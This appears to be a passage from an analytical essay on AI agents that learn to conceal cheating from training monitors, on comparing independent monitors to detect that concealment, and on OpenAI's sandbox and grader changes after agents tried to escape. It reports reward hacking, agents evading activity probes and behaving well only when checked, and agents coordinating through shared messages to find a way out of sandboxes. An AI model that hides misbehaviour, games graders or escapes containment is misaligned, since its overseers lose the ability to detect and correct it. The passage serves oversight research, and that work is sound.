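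Hochberg suggests that the network learned not to report solvable tasks and carried this habit over to unsolvable ones. Concealed cheating then spread before the network had tried reporting often enough to learn that it earned more reward. When two separate networks handled the solvable and unsolvable tasks, concealed cheating persisted in only 4 of 100 runs. Developers should therefore probably reward honest reports from the start rather than add the reward after a failure. Nobody knows whether the timing matters as much for large language models.

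### Comparing two monitors

When a training monitor flags fewer attempts, a second monitor can help show whether the cheating has stopped. Suppose an agent conceals cheating in 10 percent of its attempts. The training monitor catches 20 percent of that cheating, and an independent monitor catches 60 percent. Their flag rates then differ by

0.10 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. In 1,000 attempts, the training monitor flags 20 and the independent monitor flags 60. If the cheating had really stopped, neither would flag any.

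With these detection rates, Hochberg's formula implies that the developer would need to examine about 220 attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the agent concealed cheating in only 1 percent of attempts, the developer would need about 2,200. The formula assumes that the agent has stopped cheating overtly and that the monitors make their errors independently.

The test can miss cheating if the two monitors have the same blind spots. If each caught 20 percent of the concealed cheating in the example, each would flag 20 attempts and miss 80. Hochberg cites an experiment in which models trained to evade one probe of their internal activity also evaded some probes not used in training. An agent might also recognize when the developer is checking it and behave well only then.

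The monitors' flag rates can also differ when the agent isn't cheating. If the independent monitor wrongly flags 4 percent of honest attempts and the training monitor flags none, their rates differ by the same 4 points. The developer first needs to measure both monitors' error rates, using attempts that people have checked by other means. Even a genuine difference doesn't show that the penalty caused the concealment, because the agent might have been hiding its cheating already.

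If the developer also used the better monitor in training, and the two monitors in the example made independent errors, together they would catch 68 percent of concealed cheating. The payoff from concealed cheating would fall from 0.70 to 0.22, so the agent would cheat on fewer tasks. But concealed cheating would still have a higher payoff than giving up, and the developer would no longer have an independent monitor.

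In Chile, the mystery shoppers avoided some of these problems because they looked for different evidence, asking to buy hake instead of searching the stall as an inspector did. For an AI agent, one monitor could read its reasoning and another could test its finished work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly describes using fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and discusses the limits of each.

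### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Some of OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident strengthen its boundaries. It is rebuilding its research sandboxes on the assumption that agents may take over any single part of them. The new design blocks outbound connections by default and removes the shared service where agents had left messages, which makes it harder for them to share the work of finding a way out. Agents also lose a convenient source of software, and OpenAI has to approve the connections they legitimately need.

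Unlike these changes, OpenAI's changes to its graders might reduce an agent's reason to look for a way out. According to Hochberg, the company is expanding the graders to judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They also give credit for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This would give an agent like the one with the spreadsheet something to gain by stopping. But if the graders lower the reward whenever they detect misbehavior, that is also a penalty, and it could teach an agent to hide what it did.

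OpenAI's misalignment monitors are separate from the graders. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, including probes of a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and human responders. As described earlier, attempts that these monitors flag keep their reward, so training can reinforce misbehavior that OpenAI has already detected, unless a grader also catches it or the company fixes the task.

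With both systems in place, OpenAI could compare what its graders and its monitors flag over the course of training. If the graders flagged less and less misbehavior while the monitors kept flagging about the same amount, that would suggest agents were learning to hide it from the graders. The comparison would be fair only if OpenAI had measured both systems' error rates and had not used the monitors' results to choose between versions of a model.

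The changes have been expensive. Hochberg reports that OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run and described the cost as significant. They are also hard to evaluate because the company introduced several at once. If escapes become rarer, the cause could be better containment, the credit for stopping, or a model less inclined to escape. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving only some groups of agents credit for stopping, in otherwise identical sandboxes.

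Outsiders can't make these comparisons without the company's data. Hochberg proposes that developers report incidents and near misses to an independent body, stating whether each fix penalized the failure or removed its cause, and whether an independent monitor confirmed that it worked. No existing body appears to have both the access and the authority to collect such reports from every developer.
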